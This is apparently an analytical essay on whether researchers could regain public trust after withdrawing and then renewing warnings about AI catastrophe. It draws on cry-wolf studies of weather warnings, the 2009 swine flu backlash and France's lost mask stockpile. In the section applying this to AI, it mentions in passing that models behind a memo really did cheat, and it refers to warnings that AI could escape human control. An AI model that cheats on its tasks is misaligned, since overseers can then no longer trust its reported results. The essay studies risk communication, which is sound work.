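*Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* (Li, 2005) offers a more hopeful result, that a change of mind can be a sign of ability even before the truth is known. In its model, a consultant gives a company's owner an early report on a project and then a final one based on better information. A good consultant starts with more accurate information than a mediocre one, and in the hopeful case his information also improves faster. When his later information conflicts with his earlier information, he trusts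 the later and changes his report. A mediocre consultant has less faith in his later information and is tempted to repeat his first report, hoping it will prove right.

Li expects people to value changes of mind most where a wrong decision would do great damage, as in wars and major economic reforms. Consistency looks better where the listener would make the same decision regardless of who gave the report. Warnings of an AI catastrophe seem closer to the first situation. But Li's consultant changes his mind once, on better information, while researchers who renewed their alarm would have changed theirs twice.

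A source's reluctance to reverse itself should in principle make a reversal more convincing. The earlier example, in which a listener hears an alarm, an all-clear and a renewed alarm, assumed that each statement was a separate look at the evidence. But a source that tracks the evidence might also hate to admit a mistake without strong evidence. After declaring the danger over, it might renew its alarm with probability 0.5 if the danger is real, and only 0.02 if it is not. A listener who was certain that the source tracked the evidence would then put the danger at 61% after the renewed alarm, well above the 33% she reached after the first.

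If the listener gives the fashion explanation a 30% chance, she gets only to 16%. A source that follows fashion goes from alarm to all-clear and back one time in eight, far more often than a careful and reluctant source, so the reversal lowers her trust from 70% to 12%. The researchers' reluctance would help them with people who already believed they followed the evidence, but everyone else would need something they could check themselves.

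## How the public responds after warnings that did not come true

By Bayes' rule, a false alarm should make people trust a source less, but it should rarely stop them from taking an easy precaution against a large danger. Psychologists and disaster researchers have studied whether people behave this way, mostly with warnings about weather. Some found that false alarms led to deaths, but others found that people hardly notice them.

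### Repeated warnings in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz was studying false alarms in the 1960s, and researchers still cite his book *Cry Wolf* (1984) for the idea that people respond less after them. One of his early experiments examined how a false alarm changed people's fear of a frightening event they could not avoid. His volunteers had no precaution to take, so the experiment could not show whether a false alarm makes people less likely to act on a later warning, for example by going to the basement when they hear a siren.

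Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington gave 388 students such a decision in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). LeClerc had described the experiment in full in his doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). He left 34 of the students out of the analysis, mostly because their answers suggested they weren't taking the task seriously. Each student managed a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night, they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. Leaving the roads unsalted cost nothing on a mild night and $5,000 on a freezing one, so the cost-loss ratio was 20%.

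Most participants also had a computer program that advised them when to salt. It recommended salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the participant. A higher threshold meant fewer false alarms but more freezing nights with no warning. In the table, a compliance score of 1.00 means participants followed the advice no more often than people who never saw it would have by chance.

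| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights without a warning, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

As false alarms became rarer, trust rose by less than half a point on a six-point scale, while compliance rose and then fell sharply. The program with the fewest false alarms failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Its users gave it the highest trust rating but ignored its advice, so trust ratings alone would not have shown the drop in compliance.

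LeClerc compared two ways to increase compliance. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, much as Roulston and Smith had proposed, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling people the probability of freezing worked better. Among participants whose program used the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night from $1,050 to $991. Following the advice every time would have cost an average of $920.

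All the false alarm ratios in this experiment were above one half, so it can't show how people treat a source that is usually right. An earlier experiment in the thesis gives more direct evidence on whether a source can regain trust. It used the same salting task with two blocks of forecasts, one much less accurate than the other. When the inaccurate block came first, trust fell and did not recover during the accurate block. This suggests that a run of better forecasts may not be enough to restore trust, but a single session with little at stake doesn't prove that the loss is permanent.

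### Tornado warnings in the United States

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the ratio varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. When the false alarm ratio was higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between areas, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher.

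These effects are large, but casualty figures don't show what people did when they heard a warning. Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, usually within a few weeks, and completed 804 interviews for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). They asked whether people had taken any protective action and compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over about three years.

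People were less likely to have acted in counties with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that proved false. The coefficients imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. The researchers believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence linking false alarm ratios to protective behaviour, but they urged caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried to interview took part.

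But the same people had little idea how many false alarms they had lived through. Asked to rate how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10, nearly 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. The official ratio did not predict people's impressions once other factors were controlled for, and their impressions did not predict what they did. One likely reason for the low ratings is that a tornado had just struck in at least 14 of the 17 cases, which may well have made people forget earlier false alarms.

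Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from an online survey of about 4,000 residents of twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. Respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the actual average in their counties was about 87%. Their guesses were unrelated to the real figures, and the real figures did not predict whether people had taken action. Unexpectedly, people who guessed a higher false alarm rate were more likely to have taken shelter or gathered supplies, with the odds rising 0.8% for each extra percentage point in the guess.

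Respondents also reported more relief and gratitude after a warning came to nothing than during the warning, by 1.6 and 1.4 points respectively on a five-point scale, while their anger did not change. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, although 44% said they would be more critical of it and 38% said they would second-guess it. Many evidently expected to have more than one of these reactions.

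### Hurricanes that hit somewhere else

Robin Dillon's *Close encounters* reports that Dow and Susan Cutter found no evidence of a cry-wolf effect when South Carolina residents faced two hurricanes in 1996. Dow (1998) explained in a talk on this research that Bertha and then Fran both prompted evacuations in the state, but both came ashore in North Carolina. By the time Fran approached, residents had already been through one evacuation for a storm that missed them. Such an evacuation might be expected to damage trust more than a false tornado warning, because leaving home is far more disruptive than sheltering for a short time.

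The earlier hurricane research surveyed in LeClerc's thesis points mostly the same way. Baker found in 1991 that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again, but Burnside found in 2006 that earlier false alarms were a factor in residents' decisions to stay. Dow and Cutter suggested instead that people stay because they prefer to judge the risk themselves and don't feel that an official order takes account of their own situation.

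Bertha may have done little harm to the forecasters' reputation because people in South Carolina could see that the storm was real and had hit the state next door. LeClerc cites research on warning systems for drivers in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. This would help to explain the gap between hurricanes and tornadoes, because a tornado warning often ends with nothing visible having happened.

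Trainor and colleagues found that the public makes a similar distinction. When they asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, and a few of these people thought the forecasters had lied. The second group would presumably hold a false alarm against the forecasters far more than the first would.

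### Why the results disagree

The tornado studies measured different things, and two others add to the disagreement. Lim and colleagues report that Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service and weakened people's intention to respond in future. They also report that Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek shelter.

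| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Warning records | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Warning records | Action after a recent warning | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | People's impressions | Action after a recent warning | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Warning records | Action recalled from a past tornado | No clear difference |
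| Lim and colleagues | People's impressions | Action recalled from a past tornado | More action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impressions | Trust and intentions | Less trust, weaker intentions |
| Jauernic and van den Broeke | People's impressions | Likelihood of sheltering | Less sheltering |

People are poor judges of how many false alarms they have had, so studies based on their impressions measure something else, perhaps a general attitude to forecasters. In Trainor's survey, people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer. Distrust could therefore make people remember more false alarms, although researchers usually assume that false alarms cause the distrust.

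Lim's strange result may have a similar explanation, which is that sheltering makes people notice false alarms. Someone who shelters for an hour is likely to remember that no tornado came, while a neighbour who slept through the siren never finds out it was a false alarm. The survey can't confirm this because each person answered it only once.

It is harder to explain why counties' actual false alarm records predicted behaviour in Trainor's survey when people's impressions of those records did not. People may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, as a driver slows down at a bad junction without knowing its accident rate. Alternatively, counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that nobody measured. Simmons and Sutter controlled for the most obvious differences and still found an effect, so the first explanation is somewhat more likely.

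Lim did not find the same effect, possibly because of where and how the survey was conducted. False alarm ratios were very high across the Southeast, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. Few counties had low ratios, so a difference would be harder to detect. Lim's respondents were also recalling what they had done in some past tornado, while Trainor's were describing the previous few weeks.

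People's stated intentions call for the most caution. The 58% who told Lim they would listen more carefully next time were predicting their own behavior, and few people like to say they would ignore a warning. Studies that counted casualties or asked about a recent decision found more sign of a cry-wolf effect. Overall, the evidence suggests that frequent false alarms weaken the public's response, but many people still respond even where most warnings do not come true.

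Some forecasters have acted on this evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they had raised their threshold for issuing warnings, and so gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and left people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that there was merit in reducing false alarms. However, his own paper with Sutter suggests that an office could not expect to save lives overall by reducing false alarms at the expense of lead time, because the two had about the same effect on casualties.

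### Warning fatigue and doubt from the start

The public may also tire of warnings, whether or not they were wrong. Emergency managers often speak of "warning fatigue", and many use the term to mean the cry-wolf effect. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, writes that people take the phenomenon for granted, and that fear of it may tempt agencies to play down a flood or bushfire. Lim and colleagues came close to testing fatigue alone by counting the tornado warnings each county had received. The average was about 13 in five years, and people in counties with more warnings were no less likely to act. That is not many warnings, though, and a daily stream of alarming headlines could have a different effect.

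Even when people dismiss a warning, earlier false alarms may not be the reason. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* (Rubin, Finn and colleagues, 2015) combined 39 telephone surveys conducted for England's Department of Health during the swine flu pandemic, between May 2009 and February 2010. Each survey asked about a thousand people across the UK whether "too much fuss" was being made about the risk, and 55% of the 42,420 respondents agreed.

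The first five surveys took place before anyone in the UK had died of swine flu, and large numbers of people already thought the danger was exaggerated. Most of them can't have been reacting to the failure of the swine flu warning, because it was too early for the warning to have failed. Among people who took a side, the share who thought the danger was exaggerated moved between 47% and 71% over the nine months, with some dips around the summer and winter peaks of illness. Rubin and colleagues found the overall stability of the belief striking.

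The respondents might have been reacting to earlier health scares, but the surveys didn't ask about those. The paper mentions warning fatigue only in its introduction, as something other researchers had linked to scepticism. It is therefore a mistake to cite the 55% as a measure of the cry-wolf effect. It is better evidence that many people disbelieve warnings of an uncertain danger even when the people giving them have done nothing to lose the public's trust.

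In the surveys, men, white people, those over 65 and those in managerial or professional households were more likely to think there was too much fuss about swine flu. So were people who did not know anyone who had caught it. In the early surveys, these doubters were more likely to say they knew a lot about swine flu, but they did worse on a short test of facts about it. They also wanted less further information. A government leaflet sent to every household made no measurable difference to the belief that there was too much fuss. The doubters were more likely than others to trust their own doctor for advice and less likely to trust the Department of Health. Rubin and colleagues suggest that family doctors might reach them better with stories of people who had fallen ill than with more facts.

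### How far this applies to AI

A tornado warning covers a named area for a set time, so people can tell afterward whether it came true. A general warning that advanced AI could escape human control has no end date. Years without a catastrophe may make people doubt it but can't show that it was false, because it was about systems that nobody had yet built. If the field declared alignment easy, though, the warning would look false.

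A declaration that alignment was easy would also be much more noticeable than a failed tornado warning. People in the Southeast underestimated false alarms so badly partly because, as Trainor and colleagues point out, the Weather Service has no way of telling the public that one has occurred. The declaration would be news, so AI researchers could not count on the public missing it.

On the other hand, the AI warnings would amount to a single false alarm rather than dozens. LeClerc's students had 60 nights to learn how far to trust the program, and residents of tornado country have years. Hurricanes Bertha and Fran are a closer match, because one expensive false alarm was followed by one new warning, and the public's response did not weaken. But people in South Carolina could see that Bertha was real. Some AI warnings could have the same advantage. The models behind Jan Leike's memo really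 did cheat, so a researcher can explain that the danger was real, as Bertha was, even though the predicted harm did not come. A warning based on a theory the field later abandoned would be harder to explain, because outsiders would have nothing to look at.

Those hurricane forecasters also never told anyone that hurricanes had stopped being dangerous, and none of these studies includes a source that withdraws its warning, reassures people and then reverses itself. The nearest equivalent is a missed event, a disaster that arrives without a warning. Ripberger and colleagues found that missed events lowered trust, and LeClerc's students stopped heeding the program that missed 11 freezing nights. A false all-clear on AI might do more damage than a false alarm or a missed event, because the researchers would have told people that they were safe, not just failed to warn them. But the researchers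 could still correct their error if they noticed it before it caused harm, whereas a forecaster who misses a tornado cannot.

A household can respond to a tornado warning by going to its basement, whatever the neighbours think, but the public can do very little about AI except support or oppose what governments and companies do. A change in opinion about AI would therefore affect safety only through politics, and the tornado figures don't measure how large that effect would be. The swine flu surveys are more useful here because they describe how people judged an invisible danger they heard about from officials and the media. If about half the public thinks the fuss is excessive before any false alarm, researchers who met the same disbelief after a stand-down could not blame all of it on the stand-down. To work out how much the stand-down had contributed, they would need to know how many people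 had believed their original warnings.

The experiments on probability seem to apply more easily, since AI researchers often state their warnings as percentages. LeClerc found that stated probabilities generally made people trust forecasts more and use them better. However, when the chance of freezing was only about 17–23%, salting was still worth its cost, yet people shown the probability salted less often than people shown only a temperature. The low number seems to have reassured them. Adding explicit advice to the number helped correct this. A researcher who renewed the alarm by announcing a 10% chance of catastrophe might therefore reassure people by accident, unless she also said what she wanted done and why a 10% chance was high enough to justify it.

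## What the 2009 swine flu warning cost in public trust and preparedness

The UK surveys on swine flu ended in February 2010, four months before the loudest accusations of exaggeration, and the argument over those accusations lasted for years. The episode resembles the first half of the AI scenario in that an expert body raised a worldwide alarm, little of the feared harm followed, and the experts had to decide how to back away from their warning. It also shows what happened to governments' precautions, because France needed its supplies again in 2020.

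### From the alert to the accusations

Health officials had been preparing for a flu pandemic for years before 2009. A deadly strain of bird flu, H5N1, had infected people in Asia, and in 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked its member states to get ready in case it began to spread from person to person. The virus that spread in 2009 was a new strain of H1N1, or swine flu, which emerged in Mexico and the United States. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020), the record of a French parliamentary hearing, dates the WHO's alert to 24 April 2009. The next day the WHO declared a "public health emergency of international concern", the highest formal alert in its rules. On 11 June it declared a pandemic.

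Nobody yet knew how bad the pandemic would be. The 1918 pandemic, which killed perhaps 40–50 million people, had begun with a mild wave. Governments therefore bought enough vaccine for the worst case. France ordered 94 million doses in July, enough to give three-quarters of its population two doses each. Worldwide, many doses arrived only after infections had peaked.

The swine flu pandemic was much milder than officials had feared. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that it killed between 8,870 and 18,300 Americans in its first year, while seasonal flu killed about 36,000 in an average year. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans, when the population was much smaller.

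On 3 June 2010 the WHO said that the worst had probably passed in many parts of the world, but it kept its alert at Phase 6, the level for a full pandemic. Its critics published two coordinated attacks the same day. One was a report from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. According to Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, the report charged that the WHO had foisted a fake pandemic on the public, partly to enrich drug companies, and had changed its definition of a pandemic to do so. The other was an article in the medical journal BMJ. It described links between drug manufacturers and three experts on a WHO committee that had favoured large national stockpiles of antiviral drugs in 2004.

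The WHO replied within days that the pandemic was real, that its definition of a pandemic had not changed and that commercial interests had not influenced its decisions. It conceded only that it needed better rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. But it had revised some of its descriptions of pandemics just as the virus was emerging, and the new wording put less weight on severity. The revision did not prove bad faith, but it made the denial that the definition had changed look evasive. The WHO declared the pandemic over on 10 August 2010.

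A committee of outside experts under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the WHO's conduct and reported in May 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it faulted the WHO for having no consistent way to describe the pandemic's severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret during the crisis. A determined critic could answer that the WHO had appointed the committee itself. Others may never have heard the findings, which came almost a year after the accusation.

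The committee also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. The public complaint was that governments had done too much, while the reviewers feared that next time they would be able to do too little. (In 2014 critics accused the WHO of the opposite fault, waiting too long over Ebola.)

### The case for stepping down sooner

Sandman, writing with a colleague in late June 2010, rejected the charge that the pandemic was fake. He mostly blamed the WHO's communication for the accusation's spread from the fringe to a mainstream audience. He thought the WHO had done well at first, when it warned the world to prepare for something that might be terrible. A few months later, it needed to tell people that swine flu was turning out mild so far but could still get worse, and it never said so clearly.

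Sandman used "mild" to mean comparable to earlier pandemics that the WHO itself had called mild, but the WHO insisted on "moderate". The WHO also had a "post-peak" phase for times when infections seemed to be falling but another wave remained possible. Sandman argued that the WHO's own data fitted this description by June 2010, so it could have lowered its alert without promising that the danger was over.

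By then, most people believed that the pandemic had been mild and had almost vanished, while the WHO was still telling them that it was moderate and ongoing. Sandman thought this gap made people doubt the WHO and therefore more willing to believe that it had exaggerated on purpose. He also criticised how the WHO handled the definition and its advisers' conflicts of interest, but he considered both less serious than its failure to admit that the pandemic was mild.

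Sandman did not think the whole public had turned against the WHO, since most people had never paid it much attention. Many health professionals defended it. The damage was among people who followed it loosely, such as company executives, government officials, medical reporters and heads of foundations. They had noticed that it seemed to be overstating the danger and had then heard that it did so for money. Sandman expected the loss of their confidence to matter for decades. A similar group would decide whether to fund AI safety research again after a stand-down.

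The WHO had reason to be cautious, because the 1968 pandemic had returned to Europe after a year in a more severe form, and swine flu might have done the same. Sandman agreed that the WHO's warnings about the future were right, but he complained that people would not take them seriously while the WHO described the past year in terms that contradicted their own experience.

A French survey gives his argument some support. For *Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population*, Schwarzinger, Flicoteaux and colleagues (2010) questioned 2,253 adults in November 2009, a week before infections peaked in France. Only 36% thought the illness severe, despite months of alarming official messages. Schwarzinger and colleagues concluded that people's daily experience had counteracted those messages.

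The same survey shows why officials might have avoided the word "mild". Among people who thought the illness severe, 29% had been vaccinated or intended to be, compared with 10% of everyone else. A health agency that called the pandemic mild in the autumn of 2009 might well have persuaded fewer people to protect themselves. By June 2010, though, the main vaccination campaigns were over, so this was no longer much reason to keep the alert at its highest level.

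Sandman offered an experienced observer's judgment within weeks of the events, and we can't test whether different wording in 2010 would have changed the outcome. His explanation is also limited because disbelief in the UK surveys was already widespread when the pandemic began, and an earlier stand-down could hardly have prevented it. Standing down sooner might still have kept the confidence of people who had believed the warning.

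If Sandman is right, AI researchers who became convinced, on good evidence, that alignment was easy could not protect their credibility by continuing to warn as before, because they would look alarmist, as in the earlier worked example. The WHO at least had falling infections to guide it, but AI researchers have no such count, so they could stand down too early or too late without knowing it at the time.

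### What happened to public trust

Most surveys about swine flu began after the virus appeared, so they had no earlier measure of trust for comparison. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) includes one by chance. In spring 2009, the researchers mailed a questionnaire about bird flu to 2,400 people in French-speaking Switzerland, and swine flu broke out while the replies were coming in. They wrote to the respondents again a year later. Of the 602 people who answered both times, 450 had returned their first questionnaire before the outbreak.

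The respondents rated their trust in eight institutions that dealt with the disease. Trust in seven of them fell significantly, with the largest falls for the WHO, the drug industry and medical organisations. The exception was the governments of countries where the virus had infected people. Respondents who dropped out after the first questionnaire had been no more or less trusting than those who stayed, so a change in who replied probably doesn't explain the fall.

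The second round ran from March to June 2010, so most of the replies probably came before the attacks of 3 June. Trust had therefore been falling before the month in which Sandman thought the WHO's credibility collapsed. But accusations about conflicts of interest had been in the news since the beginning of the year, and Bangerter and colleagues suggest that these may explain why the WHO and the drug industry both lost so much trust. The study had no comparison group unaffected by swine flu, so it can't rule out a general decline in trust.

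Of those asked about the Swiss government's role, 44% thought it had played up the crisis to use up its stocks of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug, and 67% thought it had put too much pressure on people to get vaccinated. Yet 65% said they had followed the official advice on matters such as washing their hands. Medical organisations also remained the most trusted of the eight institutions, despite one of the largest falls in trust.

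The change in France was more dramatic. According to Lévy-Bruhl, Desenclos and colleagues (2018), in *Extension of French vaccination mandates*, the share of people opposed to vaccination in general rose from under 10% to almost 40% in 2010, and was still almost 25% in 2016. They attribute the rise mainly to the controversy over the 2009 vaccination campaign. If so, one episode turned many people against vaccines unrelated to swine flu, and a good part of the effect lasted at least six years.

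The French had turned against the swine flu vaccine before the alarm could have proved false, so these figures are not good evidence of a very large cry-wolf effect. In the November 2009 survey, only 17% of adults had accepted the vaccine or meant to. Among those who refused, 71% said that vaccines were not safe enough, while only 20% said that flu was not a severe disease. Critics complained that manufacturers had rushed the vaccine and that nobody had tested it properly.

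The government had also left family doctors out of the campaign and vaccinated people in special centres instead. Schwarzinger and colleagues found that 60% of people whose own doctor had recommended the vaccine accepted it, compared with 12% of those who had seen a health professional and received no such advice. Part of this gap may be because doctors recommended the vaccine to patients who were already at higher risk or more willing. Even so, the government had chosen not to use the people whom doubters were most likely to trust. Only about 8% of the population had the vaccine.

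The French public therefore seems to have reacted largely to the campaign, and only partly to the fact that the danger never appeared. AI researchers face a similar risk. If a government responded to their warning with expensive, badly designed rules, the public could blame the researchers for those rules, whether or not the warning was right.

Another French survey is easy to misread in the same way. Rey, Fressard and colleagues (2018), in *Vaccine hesitancy in the French population in 2016*, report that 46% of parents and 35% of people aged 65–75 were hesitant about vaccines. Their broad definition includes anyone who had ever accepted a vaccine while doubting that it worked. They have no figures from before 2009 for comparison, and France had been arguing about vaccines for some twenty years. The survey shows that doubt was widespread in 2016, but not how much of it came from swine flu.

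Opinions may also change more than behaviour does. Verger, Fressard and colleagues (2018), in *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France*, avoided this problem by counting the seasonal flu vaccines that pharmacies dispensed to a representative sample of about 800,000 people. Between the winters of 2006/07 and 2015/16, they followed eight groups at high risk from flu: everyone aged 65 or over and seven groups of younger people with chronic illnesses, such as diabetes.

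Vaccine uptake was rising in every group before the pandemic, and in most it rose by another 5–9% in the winter of 2009/10. The following winter it fell by 12% among people aged 65 or over, and by 13–25% in six of the seven younger groups. These are relative changes, so a 25% fall would take a group from 40% uptake to 30%. In groups that received no new recommendations afterwards, uptake had not recovered by 2015/16. That winter, 48% of people aged 65 or over collected the vaccine, far below the official target of 75%.

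The timing suggests that the 2009 campaign triggered the decline, because uptake went from rising to falling steeply within a single year. The reason uptake stayed low is less clear. Verger and colleagues think the loss of confidence played a part, but also mention growing press coverage of a scientific debate about how well flu vaccines work. Uptake also fell among some at-risk groups in the Netherlands, Spain and Canada in roughly the same years, which suggests that some of the causes were not specific to France.

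Uptake did rise by about 40% in two of the younger groups, people with coronary heart disease and people with liver disease. The health insurance fund had just begun sending both groups vouchers for a free vaccine, at the same time as new official recommendations. Two other groups had been receiving vouchers for years, and new recommendations alone made no clear difference to their uptake. Making vaccination free and easier evidently helped more than new recommendations did.

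In December 2017 the French parliament raised the number of compulsory vaccinations for young children from three to eleven. An advisory committee had recommended this because of low coverage, measles outbreaks and widespread doubts about vaccines. Coverage of the already compulsory vaccines had stayed at about 99% even while a quarter of adults said they were against vaccination. Public distrust did not stop the government from acting, but it helped persuade the government to require vaccines it had previously only recommended.

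### How France lost its mask stock

When Covid-19 reached France in January 2020, the state had about 100 million usable surgical masks and hardly any FFP2 masks, the close-fitting kind that protect the wearer. In 2009 it had held about 1.7 billion masks. Many people in France blame the decline on the treatment of Roselyne Bachelot, health minister from 2007 to 2010. Critics attacked and mocked her for ordering so many vaccines and masks for an epidemic that turned out mild. On this account, later ministers learned that preparing too much was bad for their careers, so they let the stock run down.

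Bachelot cautiously supported the idea when she testified to the Assemblée nationale in July 2020. She said the attacks had been so violent and unjust that she could understand the fears they had aroused in some of her successors, and that people had perhaps concluded that doing too much was riskier than doing too little. She would not say whether budget concerns had driven the later cuts, because she had left politics in 2012 and thought her successors should answer for themselves. She was describing what others might have felt, and her explanation also vindicated her.

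Xavier Bertrand took over from her in November 2010. In *Audition de M. Xavier Bertrand* (2020), the Assemblée nationale's record of his hearing, held the next day, he recalls a feeling after swine flu that the government had overdone things at great expense and that it was time to save money. In the autumn of 2011, a member of parliament reporting for the finance committee asked for savings at EPRUS, the agency that managed the stockpile, and Bertrand had to fight to protect its funds. This is the best evidence for a link between the backlash and preparedness. But Bertrand also said the story of the masks was about money from start to finish. He had an interest in placing the decline after his time in office, which ended in May 2012.

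The timing is a problem for the popular explanation. The two kinds of mask disappeared in different years and for different reasons.

| Date | FFP2 masks | Surgical masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | About 700 million | About 1 billion |
| May 2012, on Bertrand's account | About 600 million | About 800 million |
| 2016–17 | 0.7 million | Over 700 million |
| Start of 2020 | Under 1 million | About 100 million usable |

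Most of these figures come from *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), the report of a Senate inquiry into France's handling of Covid-19. Witnesses disagreed about some of them, and Bachelot put the total she had left behind at 2.2 billion. By all accounts, the stock was still large two years after the ridicule peaked.

The stock of FFP2 masks disappeared first because the masks expired. The state placed its last big order, for 408 million masks with a five-year shelf life, in July 2009. It bought none after the final deliveries in 2011 and destroyed the old ones as they expired, including 233 million in 2015 alone. Officials could let the stock run out without deciding to abolish it, by not replacing expired masks.

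Health officials told the inquiry that they had stopped buying FFP2 masks because of two changes in official guidance. In 2011 the High Council for Public Health advised keeping the masks for the health workers most at risk. Bertrand explained that people had found them hard to wear during the swine flu pandemic. In 2013 the government's defence and security secretariat made employers, including hospitals, responsible for protecting their own staff. The officials' account is a credible alternative to the ridicule theory, since the pandemic had given them practical reasons to doubt that everyone needed such masks.

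But the guidance does not fully explain the loss either. Sénat's *Santé publique* (2020), a summary of the inquiry's findings, notes that neither document suggested giving up the stock. The High Council had explicitly recommended that the state keep holding both kinds of mask. The state also failed to check whether employers were building up their own stocks. Deroche and colleagues suspect that the official reading of the guidance concealed other aims, notably saving money. A government that already wanted to save money would have found the new guidance convenient. The swine flu backlash may have strengthened that wish, though the inquiry's evidence does not show how much.

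A 2014 standard limited the bacteria that surgical masks could carry, and the health ministry wanted to test 613 million old masks that had no expiry date. This took four years, partly because officials waited until all the masks had reached a new central warehouse. In September 2018 a Belgian laboratory reported that the samples had failed, and in October the director general of health ordered all 613 million destroyed. That left 99 million masks, most of which would expire within about a year.

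The director general ordered only 50 million new masks, with another 50 million if the budget allowed. According to the Sénat summary, this was not enough to replace the masks that would expire by the end of 2019. A group of experts had apparently recommended a state stock of a billion surgical masks. He had their report changed before publication to refer to a "need" for a billion masks, without mentioning a stock. The health minister, Agnès Buzyn, did not learn of the shortage until 24 January 2020.

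According to the summary, the shortage resulted directly from the 2018 decision, and also from choices made earlier in the decade. Its account of the masks does not mention the ridicule of Bachelot. Fear of public mockery is a poor explanation for the 2018 decision, because an official made it out of public view, eight years after she had left the ministry. For a minister to have acted out of fear of repeating her experience, the minister would also have had to know there was a choice to make.

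The ridicule may still have had an indirect effect. In the mid-2000s, France's president and ministers pushed for the stockpile, and Bertrand believed their support had held off the accountants. If the backlash made pandemic planning unattractive to politicians, fewer of them would have asked how many masks were left. The stockpile agency also lost its independence in 2016, when it became part of a larger public health body. Bachelot thought such mergers dangerous because daily business always crowds out long-term preparation. The backlash probably made the decline easier, but expiry dates, a convenient reading of the guidance and the decisions of 2018 explain it more directly.

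A precaution can therefore disappear without anyone arguing that the danger has passed. Much of what a field would give up in a stand-down could disappear the way the masks did. Tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models go out of date as the models change, and research teams shrink if nobody replaces the people who leave. A funder who still believed the original warning might lose both by failing to renew them.

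The Senate inquiry calculated that rebuilding the stock to a billion surgical masks would have cost €27 million in October 2018. It cost €450 million during the crisis. On purchase prices alone, the cost-loss ratio was 6%, so the order was worth placing if the chance of needing the masks before they expired was above 6%. The true threshold was probably lower, because the €450 million leaves out the harm to health workers who had no masks. Even an official who was quite sceptical about pandemic warnings could have placed the order.

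## Why organisations accused of false alarm hesitate to warn again

The WHO declared swine flu an international emergency, and critics accused it of faking the emergency. It was still responsible for declaring the next one. In 2014 it took four and a half months to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, and some researchers think the swine flu accusations contributed to the delay. If they are right, a false alarm can make the people who should give the next warning hold back, even while the public is still willing to listen.

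### How blame raises the threshold

In the earlier example of a $1 million precaution that prevents a $100 million loss, an organisation that cared only about the public would warn at any probability above 1%. If it also expected a false alarm to bring hostile inquiries and lost funding, and counted these as a $10 million loss, it would warn only above 10%. At a 10% chance of disaster, warning costs it $10 million on average, made up of $1 million for the precaution and a 90% chance of losing another $10 million. Silence also costs $10 million on average, because it carries a 10% chance of losing $100 million.

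If a warning always prevents the loss, the organisation should warn when the probability of harm exceeds (C + F) / (L + M + F). C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it prevents. F is the blame the organisation expects for a false alarm, and M is the blame it expects for failing to warn of a real disaster. The figures below are illustrative.

| Blame for a false alarm | Blame for a missed disaster | Probability needed before warning |
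|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1% |
| $10 million | None | 10% |
| $10 million | $100 million | 5% |
| None | $100 million | 0.5% |

Blame for missed disasters lowers the threshold for warning again, but by less. In this example, $10 million of blame for false alarms raises the threshold tenfold, and adding $100 million of blame for missed disasters then only halves it.

A higher threshold means a later warning. If the estimated probability doubles every month, an organisation waiting for 10% will warn a little over three months after one waiting for 1%. This delay does not depend on the audience, so even a minister who would gladly have acted at 1% is not warned until the estimate reaches 10%.

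Delays have many causes, though, and outsiders see only the delay. The Ebola case is useful because journalists obtained some of the WHO's internal emails, in which staff gave one another reasons for the delay at the time.

### The Ebola declaration

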